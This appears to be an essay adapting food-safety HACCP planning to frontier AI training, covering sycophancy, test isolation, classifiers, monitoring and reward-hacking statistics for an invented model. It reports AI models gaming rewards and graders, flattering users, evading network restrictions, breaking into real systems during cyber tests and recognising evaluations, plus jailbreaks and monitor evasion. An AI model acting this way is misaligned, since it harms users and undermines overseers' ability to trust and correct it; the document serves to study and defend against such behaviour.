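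### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Among other changes, the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like agreement, so such a reward can encourage flattery. OpenAI believed that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

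Before release, the standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release evaluation for sycophancy that could confirm their concern, and it released the model.

The trial was worse than uninformative because it measured whether people liked the model, and flattery probably made them like it more. An increase in the hazard could therefore have looked like an improvement in the product. The sulphite-reducing clostridia count in infant formula at least rose when there were more of the bacteria it could detect.

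HACCP would have offered two chances to prevent this. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy as a risk, so a hazard analysis could have listed it and required a test. The new reward was also a process change, which a canner would have had to clear with a processing authority. In a similar review, reviewers might have asked which existing control the new reward could weaken.

Neither safeguard would have been certain to work. A review team might have missed the interaction between rewards, and someone would still have had to choose a limit for a sycophancy test in 2025. But the testers' unease was itself evidence. OpenAI later said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the numerical results looked good. That was sensible, because experienced testers can notice hazards that nobody yet knows how to measure.

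### When testing is the hazardous step

Another weakness is that a misconfigured test can give a model access to real systems. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

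In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. The models treated a real situation as a test, which is the reverse of the mistake that usually worries evaluators.

The company's mistake was at least as important. A cybersecurity test asks a model to attack something, so the test environment must be isolated. Telling the model that everything is simulated also removes a reason for it to hold back. Once the isolation failed, the only remaining safeguard was the model's judgement, which the test instructions had undermined.

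eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that Meta also disclosed a model accessing a real organisation during an evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion from later testing that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. If that is right, OpenAI already had an adequate control but was applying it too late in the process.

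A HACCP team should therefore treat testing as a step with its own hazards, as it would a food plant laboratory that grows dangerous bacteria for its tests. Isolation is a strong candidate for a critical control point. The limit could be zero open connections from the test environment to the outside, which, unlike a limit on misalignment, is easy to state and monitor. Software could check this before each run by trying to reach an outside address. The check has to cover every route, including shared services that have internet access.

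OpenAI has moved in this direction. After the Hugging Face incident, it isolated high-risk work more strictly, aiming to prevent one compromised program from reaching the internet by itself. In November, it described its safeguards from training to release in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), describes two measures that would fit easily into a HACCP plan: work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, and OpenAI can stop the output of its research models within 35 seconds of an order.

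OpenAI's monitoring rules also resemble a food plant's hold on suspect cans. When the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, OpenAI alerts its safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, which rightly makes pausing the default. However, the alert can go out up to 30 minutes after the system first surfaces the activity, so a dangerous run could continue for an hour. A model that can break into well-protected systems on its own could do a lot of damage in that time.

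### Filtering requests and answers

Once a model is in use, its developer can check every exchange instead of relying on a sample of tests. An input classifier examines what the user asks, and an output classifier examines the answer as the model produces it. If either classifier's score for dangerous content exceeds a set threshold, the software blocks the request or cuts off the answer, which makes this the closest equivalent in the whole process to a food plant's metal detector.

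In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how well classifiers block jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They trained the classifiers on artificial examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content, then tested them with 10,000 artificial jailbreaks. The classifiers reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased refusals of ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computing.

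That is about a twentyfold reduction, or 1.3 log, far less than canning achieves. Unlike spores, attackers can also try again. If each attempt independently had a 4.4% chance of success, 50 attempts would have about a 90% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.956^50). In practice, repeated attempts aren't independent, and a developer that spots them can block the account. The classifiers therefore need usage monitoring alongside them, and under Codex both would be critical control points if neither were enough alone.

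Under its current policy, Anthropic commits to keeping its classifiers at least as robust as its first ones. This is a minimum standard for a control, although an auditor would need to know which attacks to use for the comparison. A developer also has to keep finding new attacks, because people invent and share new jailbreaks.

Anthropic has automated part of this work. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a system the company built to search for jailbreaks of its biological-weapons classifiers. The goal was to match or exceed the combined findings of all participants in Anthropic's bug bounties, which pay outsiders for successful attacks. Anthropic recorded the goal as completed in October 2026, after comparing the system with bounties that ran from April to September. An automated attacker is especially useful for verification because the company can rerun it whenever it changes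 the model or the classifiers. A bounty takes longer, but its participants may try attacks that the system would miss.

Even a good classifier also has to be running to work as a safeguard. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed that a gap in its classifiers lasted eleven months before the company noticed it. As a result, the company revised its earlier risk assessment for known chemical and biological weapons, though it still rated the risk as low. A food plant treats everything made since the last good check as suspect, and by that standard eleven months of conversations could be suspect.

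Food plants guard against this kind of failure by regularly passing test pieces of metal through the detector. A developer could send known forbidden requests through every route customers use to reach the model and confirm that the classifiers block them. Daily checks would cut the longest time a gap could go undetected from months to about a day. The list of routes would need to include exemptions for trusted customers, so staff could tell a deliberate exemption from a mistake.

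### Monitoring use and controlling changes

Some misuse is visible only over time. A user might split a dangerous project into requests that look harmless separately, or an agent might gradually work around its restrictions. Slower monitoring can cover a whole conversation or several days of activity. In 2024, Anthropic described a layered design in which a lightweight model scans the traffic and passes anything suspicious to a more capable model for detailed analysis.

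OpenAI's monitoring now starts with detectors that read a model's internal activity at every token. When they find something of concern, more powerful automated investigators examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI requires this for all reward training and evaluations in which models above a certain capability use tools, and for all such use of Astra. It estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored, which is a lot, but it covers every run instead of a sample. OpenAI's August announcement doesn't give the rates of missed violations or false alarms, and without them no one can calculate how much the monitoring reduces the hazard.

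The miss rates of layered safeguards can be multiplied together only if the layers fail independently. If a classifier and a monitor each miss 10% of attacks for unrelated reasons, together they miss 1%. If both fail on the same disguised requests, they may still miss nearly 10%. A developer should therefore test the layers together, using attacks designed to get past all of them.

Employees can also undo a safeguard by changing a setting. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims about "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company said someone had bypassed the usual review and changed Grok's standing instructions without authorisation. It promised to publish the instructions and add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review. The change didn't involve retraining, so a developer that tested only new versions of the model would have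 missed it.

A HACCP plan could require approval and safety tests before any change to a model's version, instructions, tools or classifier settings. Software could block changes that lack a recorded approval. Most of this is ordinary change control, so it would be a prerequisite programme, but it deserves the same attention as a critical control point because a single change can disable one. The tests should be quick enough that staff have little incentive to bypass them, and urgent repairs should have a separate procedure.

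### Recall

If these controls fail, a developer that runs the model on its own computers can withdraw it. OpenAI first changed GPT-4o's standing instructions to reduce its flattery, then spent about 24 hours restoring the previous version. Such a withdrawal is faster and more complete than most food recalls because customers have nothing to return. But it requires the developer to keep an older version ready and to know that it is safer.

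Withdrawing a model doesn't undo what it has already done. Shutting down Claude Mythos 5 wouldn't have removed its malicious package from the public repository or from the computer of anyone who had installed it. A recall plan for an agent that writes code or takes other actions should therefore include records of what the agent changed, so that the developer or customer can find and reverse those changes.

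A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall them. It can delete its own copy and ask others to do the same, but people can keep and share theirs. Restricting who receives the weights may not prevent this. In 2023, about a week after Meta began offering its LLaMA model to approved researchers, someone posted the weights publicly online. Unlike contaminated food, which eventually spoils or gets eaten or thrown away, copied weights last indefinitely, and their users can improve them.

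The developer's classifiers and monitoring are separate from the model's weights, so someone running a private copy can leave them out. A limit for publishing weights therefore has to be stricter than one for hosting the same model, and it has to count only the protections that an attacker can't remove. Someone who steals the weights can also run the model without these safeguards, so a developer that relies on them has to treat the security of its weights as essential to controlling the hazard.

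## What would a written plan contain, and where does the comparison with food break down?

A HACCP team records its decisions on a worksheet, with one row for each critical control point. The example below uses an invented company, model and limits. Real cases are used only to test whether its entries make sense.

The model, here called Larch, goes through reward training on 10 million episodes (single attempts at a task), spread evenly over 50,000 coding tasks. Some of the tasks have flawed scoring, so an attempt can earn full marks by cheating. The hazard is that Larch learns to cheat on these tasks and then also cheats when it works for users. A user who asks it to repair a payment system might get code that passes every test but still charges customers twice.

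Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives good reason to treat this hazard as significant. By spring 2026 the company was producing training environments (tasks with their tools and scoring) faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month. During the freeze it flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

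The four Codex questions point to reward training as the control point. Care in writing tasks is a prerequisite programme, and Anthropic's figure suggests that it isn't enough. Specific controls exist, such as making test files read-only. Later patches reduce cheating but don't eliminate it. The remaining question is whether control during reward training reduces the hazard to an acceptable level, and Larch's team can't yet answer it.

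The table follows the Codex worksheet and adds the control from the hazard analysis. For comparison, it includes the example of frozen cooked beef patties from NACMCF's guidelines.

| Entry | Beef patties | Larch (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Step | Cooking | Training by reward |
| Hazard | *Salmonella* and dangerous *E. coli* in the raw meat | A habit of cheating, learned from flawed tasks, that carries into users' work |
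| Control | Heat | Staff certify every task before use; software gives no reward to an attempt that changes protected files |
| Critical limit | Oven settings, belt speed, and patty thickness and composition that give every patty the equivalent of 155°F for 16 seconds | No uncertified tasks; no confirmed cheating in 3,000 random episodes from each block of 100,000 |
| Monitoring | Staff measure the oven conditions, continuously where possible | After each block, a detector reads the sample, and staff who don't write tasks read every episode it flags |
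| Corrective action | Correct the cause, decide what happens to the patties, record both | Pause training, withdraw the task, read 27,000 more episodes, and return to a clean checkpoint if the habit has spread |
| Verification | Check the monitoring each shift, review records monthly, and have independent experts review the whole system yearly | Plant 200 known cheating episodes a week, have a second person read dismissed flags, and test the finished model on tasks with no honest solution |
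| Records | Readings, deviations and repairs | Task versions and certificates, samples, flags, decisions and checkpoints |

### What do 3,000 clean episodes show?

Suppose first that the team takes only one random sample of 3,000 episodes from the whole run and finds no cheating. If a fraction p of all episodes involve cheating, the chance of a clean sample of n episodes is (1 − p)^n, as with contaminated food. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

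p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the same formula for a small medical trial in which no patient has had a particular side effect. For 3,000 episodes, the formula gives an upper limit of about 0.1%, so Larch's training could contain up to 10,000 cheating episodes out of 10 million. Larch would reach that total if 50 of the 50,000 tasks were flawed and it cheated on all 200 attempts at each.

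This bound assumes the detector never misses a case. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to pooling medical studies, cautions that finding no side effects doesn't prove there were none, and recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If the detector catches a share s of cheating episodes, the team must divide the bound by s. If s is 80%, the bound rises to 0.125%, or 12,500 episodes.

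| Share of cheating caught | 95% upper bound | Episodes in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.100% | 10,000 |
| 86% | 0.116% | 11,600 |
| 80% | 0.125% | 12,500 |
| 61% | 0.164% | 16,400 |

The 86% and 61% come from an experiment in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, in which Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained copies of the open model gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution that included a rule against gaming evaluations. They then rewarded these copies, and the original model, for cheating on coding tasks. In one test, monitoring caught 86% of the original model's cheating but only 61% of the copies' cheating. So a catch rate measured on one model is only an assumption when a team applies it to another. The calculation gives no bound for a kind of cheating that the detector never recognises.

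False alarms matter too. *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection*, which concerns disease surveys, gives the chance of a positive result as:

p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Se is the share of real cases that the test catches, and Sp is the share of healthy subjects it correctly clears. If Larch's detector wrongly flags 5% of honest episodes, a clean sample of 3,000 produces about 150 flags. The plan takes 100 such samples, one per block, so staff would have about 15,000 flags to read, which would take 1,250 hours at five minutes each. A frontier developer can manage that, but people who read mostly false alarms may start to dismiss flags too readily. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed flagged environments as false positives, which left flawed ones in training for longer. If Larch's reviewers wrongly dismiss one real case in ten, the overall catch rate falls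 from 80% to 72%, and the bound rises to about 13,900 episodes.

The plan requires a sample from every block because the model keeps changing during training, and a single sample from the whole run would show only the average rate of cheating. If Larch cheats in 10,000 episodes, that average is 0.1% whether the episodes are spread evenly over the run or all fall in the final block. In the second case, however, Larch is cheating in a tenth of its attempts when training ends.

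Sampling every block means reading 300,000 episodes, which is realistic, since Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand training transcripts for Claude Mythos Preview. If all 300,000 were clean, the bound for the whole run would fall to about 0.001%, or 125 episodes with the 80% detector. The team could also sample new or recently edited tasks more heavily. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* distinguishes such risk-based sampling from representative sampling. A risk-based sample is better for finding faults, but the simple formula above works only for a random sample.

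If the team finds one case, the plan calls for withdrawing the task and reading 27,000 more episodes from the same block. If these are clean, the upper bound for that block is about 0.02%, and training can continue. Abandoning the run after every case would be unreasonable because, as *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens* points out, a single positive doesn't show that the true rate is above the chosen threshold. If Larch cheats in only one episode in 10,000, a tenth of the 0.1% bound, the 80% detector will still find at least one case in about 21 of the 100 blocks.

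Anthropic's figures for Mythos Preview show that one sample could easily miss a real problem. The model tried to get round network restrictions in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. Even with a perfect detector, a sample of 3,000 episodes would have a 78% chance of including at least one attempt and a 26% chance of including at least one success. Anthropic called this behaviour "highly concerning", but its rate was below 0.1%, the lowest rate that a clean sample of this size can rule out.

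### How much cheating is safe?

NACMCF lists what a team needs to know to set a cooking limit for beef patties: the probable number of pathogens in the raw meat, their resistance to heat, the factors that affect heating, and the part of the patty that heats slowest. From this, the team can work out what oven conditions will reduce *Salmonella* by a factor of, say, 100,000.

Larch's team has only part of the equivalent information. It can count flawed tasks and measure how quickly rewards make cheating more common, but it doesn't know how a given rate of cheating in training translates into cheating on users' work, or which kinds of work would be worst affected.

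Suppose users give Larch a million coding jobs a day. The habit would spoil ten jobs a day if it affected one in 100,000, and 10,000 if it affected one in 100. Either could happen after a training run in which a sample of 3,000 episodes was clean. The team chose that sample size because that was how many episodes it could read, and no experiment has shown that the remaining risk is acceptable.

There is good evidence that a large amount of cheating in training is dangerous. Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulated scenarios, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other simulated systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and to give advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor the public models Anthropic tested behaved as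 badly.

This experiment compares a heavy dose with a much lighter one, so it can't locate a safe level between them. The effect also varies with the type of work. After Khursheed and colleagues rewarded gpt-oss-20b for cheating, its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on one set of impossible coding problems, but only slightly on a set of software repair tasks and a set of short tasks with exploitable grading. No single conversion factor from training to use could describe all three results.

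Records from real models could help developers estimate how behaviour in training predicts behaviour in use. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos Preview and found attempts to get round restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions, mostly from earlier versions of the model. This isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% in training, because an episode can contain many completions and the two figures cover different behaviour. Developers could start to make the estimate if they measured the same behaviour in the same way at both stages, over many models.

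Until someone does this, "no cheating in 3,000 episodes" is a provisional trigger for action rather than a validated critical limit. Sperber objected to HACCP on farms because most steps there have no definitive control point, and the same objection applies to Larch's reward training.

### One training run or 100 batches?

A cannery cooks the same kind of beans every day, so it can confirm repeatedly that its process works. Codex Alimentarius calls for a plant to show, when it first puts its HACCP system into operation, that it can achieve control consistently under production conditions. A frontier developer might do only a few major training runs a year, each with different data, tasks and software, so one successful run is weak evidence of consistent control.

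However, much of the work within a run repeats. Larch makes millions of attempts under similar conditions, and developers can inspect it at each saved checkpoint. Treating a block of episodes as a batch is reasonable for monitoring.

The comparison is weaker for predicting what comes next, because rewarding a model for cheating makes it more likely to cheat again, while an underheated can has no effect on the following can. A clean block of training therefore gives limited reassurance about later ones, and a bad block may affect everything trained after it.

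Small training runs are another source of repetition. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied 325 runs on coding tasks with known loopholes, using models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. To predict when a model would first cheat in at least half of its attempts, they built a simulator that gives each task probabilities of a correct answer, a cheat and some other result. It repeatedly draws outcomes and updates the probabilities, using patterns learned from earlier training runs.

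After learning from ten runs of the smaller model, the simulator predicted when cheating would typically begin for eight training recipes on the larger one. Its median predictions were off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five actual runs of each recipe. Deng and colleagues also used it to choose an order for the training tasks, which let a model train almost twice as long before cheating took over. Putting easy tasks before hard ones made cheating worse.

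This is encouraging evidence that a developer can validate some training choices before an expensive run. But the simulator predicts when cheating reaches 50%, which is 500 times the bound in Larch's plan, and the larger model is tiny compared with frontier models. The experiments also showed that a model's initial cheating rate doesn't determine when cheating takes over, and that identical recipes can give quite different results. So Larch's team can't rely on finding no cheating in a sample at the start, or on a single small trial.

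Researchers have also tested controls similar to those in Larch's plan. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found in small experiments that reward hacking made models more misaligned in general, and that training in environments that were harder to hack reduced the effect. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compared several ways of discouraging cheating in a 4-billion-parameter model. The best worked about as well as training in an environment without the loophole.

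Food companies set minimum processing conditions by studying the worst case, according to Food Safety Magazine. A small model is unlikely to be the worst case, because a more capable one can find exploits that the small one can't. Anthropic says that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance. Experiments on small models are therefore better for ruling out weak controls than for proving that a control will work on a frontier model such as Larch.

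### When the detector affects the model

Checking a model during training can make its cheating harder to detect if the result influences the reward, while checking an oven's temperature has no such effect on bacteria. Letting a grader see the model's reasoning carries the same risk. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that a detector's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked during training.

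Larch's plan reduces this problem by keeping the detector's score out of the reward. When Anthropic added a real-time classifier to its higher-risk training environments, it took a similar precaution by modifying the classifier so that training wouldn't encourage models to evade it.

Even so, the detector influences which model the team keeps. Suppose that out of 100 training runs, 60 would produce cheating that the detector catches, 10 would produce cheating that it misses, and 30 would produce none. If the team restarts whenever the detector catches cheating, it will eventually accept one of the other 40 runs, 10 of which produce undetected cheating. The detector therefore lowers the chance of accepting a model that cheats from 70% to 25%, which is still far from safe.

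The planted episodes in the verification entry check whether the detector still works. If it catches 160 out of 200, its true catch rate is probably between 74% and 85%. But that estimate applies only to cheating like the planted examples, which are based on forms of cheating people already know about. The team would need to add new examples whenever it discovered a new form of cheating.

Existing data could help calibrate the detector. METR (2025) published 10,919 transcripts of AI agents at work, covering 21 models and 403 tasks. The best detector scored 0.96 for reward hacking, meaning it ranked a random cheating transcript above a random honest one 96% of the time. However, nobody had manually reviewed 8,229 of the transcripts presumed to be honest, and METR expected about 6% of those labels, or roughly 490, to be wrong. A team would need to check the labels more carefully before using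 them to confirm a cheating rate as low as 0.1%.

Developers could also plant easily exploited tasks, called canaries, among a model's tests and watch whether it starts to cheat on them. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* lists whether canaries are effective as a question for research. A model might recognise an obvious trap, so if it didn't cheat, the result would be hard to interpret.

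Testing the finished model has a similar weakness, and models sometimes recognise tests. Before letting employees use Mythos Preview widely as an agent, Anthropic set aside 24 hours for about a dozen kinds of alignment assessment. The tests found no coherent misaligned goals, but they missed the most concerning behaviour, which appeared only during later monitored use. Anthropic said this happened because its automated auditor struggled to imitate very long work sessions, the worst behaviour was rare, and the short deadline encouraged testers to concentrate on blatant failures. Larch's verification should therefore continue after employees start using the model.

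### What counts as cheating, and for whom?

"A habit of cheating" is too broad for the hazard column. Codex warns that grouping hazards can hide differences in how to control them. For example, spore-forming bacteria may need a different treatment from other bacteria. In Larch's case, read-only test files stop a model from altering the tests, but not from inventing results or writing code that works only for the examples in the tests.

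Cheating may also be hard to recognize. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even when the task instructions hadn't mentioned one. The model was also adding many disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. A detector that looked only for altered tests would have missed both. Larch's worksheet needs a separate entry for each known kind of cheating, and someone has to keep adding new ones.

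Deciding what level is acceptable is harder still. Codex defines the acceptable level of a hazard by the food's intended use, and a frozen beef patty has one main use. But Larch can write a video game or the software for a hospital's infusion pumps. A shortcut that causes a minor fault in the game could kill a patient in the pump software, so the same cheating rate can't be acceptable for both.

Food makers face a milder form of this problem. They have to plan for known misuse, such as people stirring soup mix into a dip without cooking it, and Codex advises stronger controls for food meant for vulnerable people. A developer that hosts its model can learn about unexpected uses faster than a soup company, because it can study the requests it receives. It could then set stricter conditions for particular uses, such as requiring a qualified engineer to check any code for medical equipment.

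Larch's team therefore doesn't have to predict every use before writing a plan. It can set a limit for the most dangerous use it allows, and review that limit when customers find new uses. But a limit strict enough for infusion pumps may be impossible to meet, and a company selling a general-purpose model has a strong commercial reason not to prohibit valuable uses.

### Discarding a batch or a model

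A food company can usually afford to destroy a batch that it can't reprocess or put to another use, but a frontier developer that scraps a finished model loses months of work and a lot of computing.

Checkpoints reduce how much training has to be discarded. When Anthropic noticed the odd notes and disclaimers in February, it went back to a checkpoint from before Mythos Preview had learned them, losing three days of reward training. It then changed the environments to stop the model from learning them again. In HACCP terms, Anthropic identified the affected product, dealt with the cause and restored control.

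Frequent sampling would also limit how much of Larch's training the team might have to repeat. Suppose cheating starts in one episode in 10,000 and doubles with each block. With an 80% catch rate, the team has a 97% chance of finding it within four blocks. Going back to the start of those blocks would mean repeating 4% of the reward training. If the team checked only at the end of the run, it might have to repeat nearly all of the reward training.

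The team could also divert Larch to a less demanding use, such as internal research where people check all its work. This is riskier than turning imperfect food into a different product, because an internal model can still write code that affects later models. The team would therefore have to set a separate limit for internal research.

A manager still has an incentive to call a suspicious result a false alarm if acting on it would delay the release. The plan should therefore state, before training begins, what evidence is enough to dismiss a flag and what evidence requires a rollback. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing flags.

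### Which entries could a developer fill in now?

A developer could write much of this plan today. The table separates the entries that need only effort from the ones that need new evidence.

| Entry | Can fill in now | Needs research |
|---|---|---|
| Step | Where each task enters training, and when to save checkpoints | How far an early fault affects later training |
| Hazard | Known kinds of cheating and known uses | Ways to find kinds that nobody has seen |
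| Control | Task certification and protected files | How well these work on frontier models |
| Critical limit | No uncertified tasks and no changed test files | A safe cheating rate for each important use |
| Monitoring | Sample sizes, schedules and responsible staff | A reliable catch rate for a model that keeps changing |
| Corrective action | Rules for pausing, withdrawing tasks and rolling back | A test that the habit has gone, rather than become hidden |
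| Verification | Planted episodes and second readers | Whether canaries and final tests predict behaviour in use |
| Records | All the items in Larch's plan | None |

The entries in the middle column are useful even without the rest. Anthropic traced the accidental training on its models' reasoning, which Redwood Research criticised, to several misconfigurations in its training software. It also found problems caused by messy code that had built up over time. It now requires environments and rewards to follow an agreed specification, and it required every repaired environment to pass a new review before returning to training. Larch's developer could adopt both rules without knowing what cheating rate is safe.

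The most important gap is the lack of a known safe rate of flawed tasks. A developer could begin to study this with little computing by training copies of a small model on sets of tasks in which 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% are flawed, then measuring how often each copy cheats on realistic jobs. Ten runs at each level, or 40 in total, would take about 1,100 processor-hours if they used as much processor time on average as Deng and colleagues' runs. This excludes the tests afterwards.

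The developer could then repeat the experiment with larger models. If the relationship between flawed tasks and later cheating stayed similar or changed predictably with size, the results could support a cautious limit on flawed tasks for a frontier model. If it changed unpredictably, the developer would have no sound basis for accepting any known flawed tasks. The Codex remedy would then be to remove those tasks or change how the developer trains the model.

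## Who would check the plan and its records?

Larch's developer could fill in much of its worksheet now, but outsiders would have little reason to trust a plan that only the developer had read. A food plant has to show its HACCP plan and daily readings to a government inspector. Doing the same for a frontier model means deciding who reads the records, how much they can see, and what they can do if they find something wrong.

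### When the law requires a plan

Regulators usually tell companies either which methods to use or which results to achieve. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) analyses a third approach, in which the law requires a company to study its own hazards, write a plan for controlling them and, usually, follow that plan. HACCP is one of the paper's main examples, alongside American rules on chemical accidents and pollution.

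| Type of rule | What it fixes | Example in food | Possible example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology-based | The method | A retort must have a device that permanently records its temperature | Graders must not receive a model's reasoning |
| Performance-based | The result | At most 12 of 51 chicken samples may contain *Salmonella* | A model may cheat in at most a set share of test runs |
| Management-based | The planning | A plant must write and follow a HACCP plan | A developer must write and follow a plan for its training run |

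The main argument for management-based regulation is that companies know their own processes better than any regulator. Coglianese and Lazer think it suits industries where regulators can't cheaply measure results and companies differ or change quickly. Food meets both conditions, since contamination is hard to measure and, as the FDA observed, no two juice processors have the same ingredients, techniques and buildings.

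Coglianese and Crum (2025) apply the idea to AI in *Leashes, not guardrails*. They consider AI too varied and changeable for fixed rules. For example, a ban on using race as an input won't prevent discrimination if a model can infer race from postcodes. They would instead require companies to document what a system is for and how it could fail, manage those risks continuously, and open the records to regulators or outside auditors.

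This argument applies less well to frontier developers than to food plants, because there are only a few developers and they build models in much the same way. A regulator could therefore write some uniform rules, such as one against showing a model's reasoning to its grader. Coglianese and Crum accept specific rules for well-understood problems. The case for letting each company write its own plan is stronger for reward hacking, because new models cheat in new ways.

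Evidence that management-based rules work is mixed. Coglianese and Crum cite the study of juice described earlier, but the juice rule required treatment as well as planning. A Massachusetts law is a better test of planning alone, because it required companies to write plans for using fewer toxic chemicals but not to follow them. In one survey, about 80% of facilities said they had done at least some of the projects they identified. The state's toxic emissions fell by 87% during the 1990s, faster than the national average, but Coglianese and Lazer note that many other New England states without such a law also beat the average.

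### Why a company might not look hard for hazards

Coglianese and Lazer use a simple calculation to show how a badly designed rule can discourage planning. Suppose a company thinks a hazard analysis has a 10% chance of finding an improvement worth $1 million to it. The analysis is then worth $100,000 on average, and the company will do it voluntarily if it costs less than that. Now add a 10% chance that the analysis reveals a hazard that the regulator will make the company spend $2 million to fix. The average value becomes:

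0.1 × $1,000,000 − 0.1 × $2,000,000 = −$100,000

A law that only punishes companies for ignoring hazards they have found gives them a reason not to look for them. HACCP rules avoid this by requiring companies both to analyse hazards and to act on what they find, but this works only if regulators can recognise a poor analysis.

Government inspectors at American meat plants could check whether staff followed the HACCP plan, but often couldn't judge whether the plan was any good. Coglianese and Lazer report that the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant HACCP violations in 44 of them, even though inspectors were already on site. The hazard analysis was incomplete in 42 cases. The reviews covered less than 1% of plants, so the national rate may have differed. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said that reviewing every plan in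 their areas could take up to five more years.

On each visit to a fish processor, the FDA inspector examined one product line. About half the time, that line wasn't running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork.

Companies can exploit these gaps without lying outright. Coglianese and Lazer point out that a company gains little by listing a hazard that inspectors are unlikely to notice, especially if it is expensive to fix. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar pattern in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where research found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge despite formal compliance. An AI developer that finds reward hacking late in training may have to repeat weeks of work, so it has the same temptation to overlook the problem.

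Checking plans in advance is easier when there are few developers, as in frontier AI. Canada approved fish processors' HACCP plans in advance, while the FDA, which had fewer resources for each plant, checked them only afterwards. A regulator responsible for six developers could read every plan closely before training began, which was never realistic for thousands of meat plants. It would still need staff who understand reward training, and it would have to review each plan again after every important change.

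### Which records would let an outsider reconstruct a training run?

Aviation is a useful model. According to Kierans and colleagues, the aircraft software standard DO-178C requires documentation and traceability throughout the software's life so that authorities can audit it. Traceability means that people can find out where any part of the finished product came from and who approved it.

No standard yet lists the equivalent records for a frontier model. The table gives a proposed minimum set, based on the failures described in earlier sections.

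| Record | What it should contain | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Data versions | A digital fingerprint of each dataset, its sources, and the filter and threshold applied | Did a suspect batch enter this model? |
| Training code and settings | The exact software version, settings and order of training | What process produced these weights? |
| Reward code | Each version of every task and grader, with the exact text the grader received | What behaviour earned a reward? |
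| Changes | What changed, when, why, and who approved it | Did an unreviewed change come before the problem? |
| Deviations | When the fault began, when staff noticed it, which episodes it affected, and what happened to the model | Did the developer find the cause and contain the damage? |
| Checkpoints | A fingerprint of each saved model and a link to the one before it | Where is the last clean version? |
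| Evaluation logs | The model tested, the settings, and every result, including abandoned tests | Did the developer choose only the favourable results? |
| Release decision | The evidence considered, objections, conditions, and the names of those who decided | Who accepted the remaining risk, and why? |

Suppose customers report that Larch's code charges people twice. An auditor could match the released model to its final checkpoint, then find the payment software tasks it trained on. The reward records might show that one grader checked only whether a payment went through. The change log would show who approved that grader, and the deviation log would show whether anyone had already flagged it. If someone had, and the release decision doesn't mention it, the auditor could question the people who made that decision.

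Repeating a whole run to check its records would be far too expensive. The auditor can instead pick 300 recorded episodes at random and grade them again with the recorded version of the grader. If 1% of the recorded scores are wrong, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong score (1 − 0.99^300). AI graders may score the same episode slightly differently each time, so the auditor would need to allow for normal variation.

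Storage shouldn't be a serious obstacle. If each of Larch's 10 million episodes took up 50 kilobytes, all of them would fit into 500 gigabytes, less than many laptops hold. It is harder to get separate teams to record their changes in the same way, so that the records stay correctly linked.

Software can make the records hard to alter later. Each new entry includes a fingerprint of the previous one, so changing an old entry creates a mismatch with the next one. If the developer sends the latest fingerprint to an outside body every day, it can't replace the whole set of records unnoticed. This doesn't prevent someone from entering false information, just as a permanent temperature chart doesn't help if the thermometer was in the wrong place.

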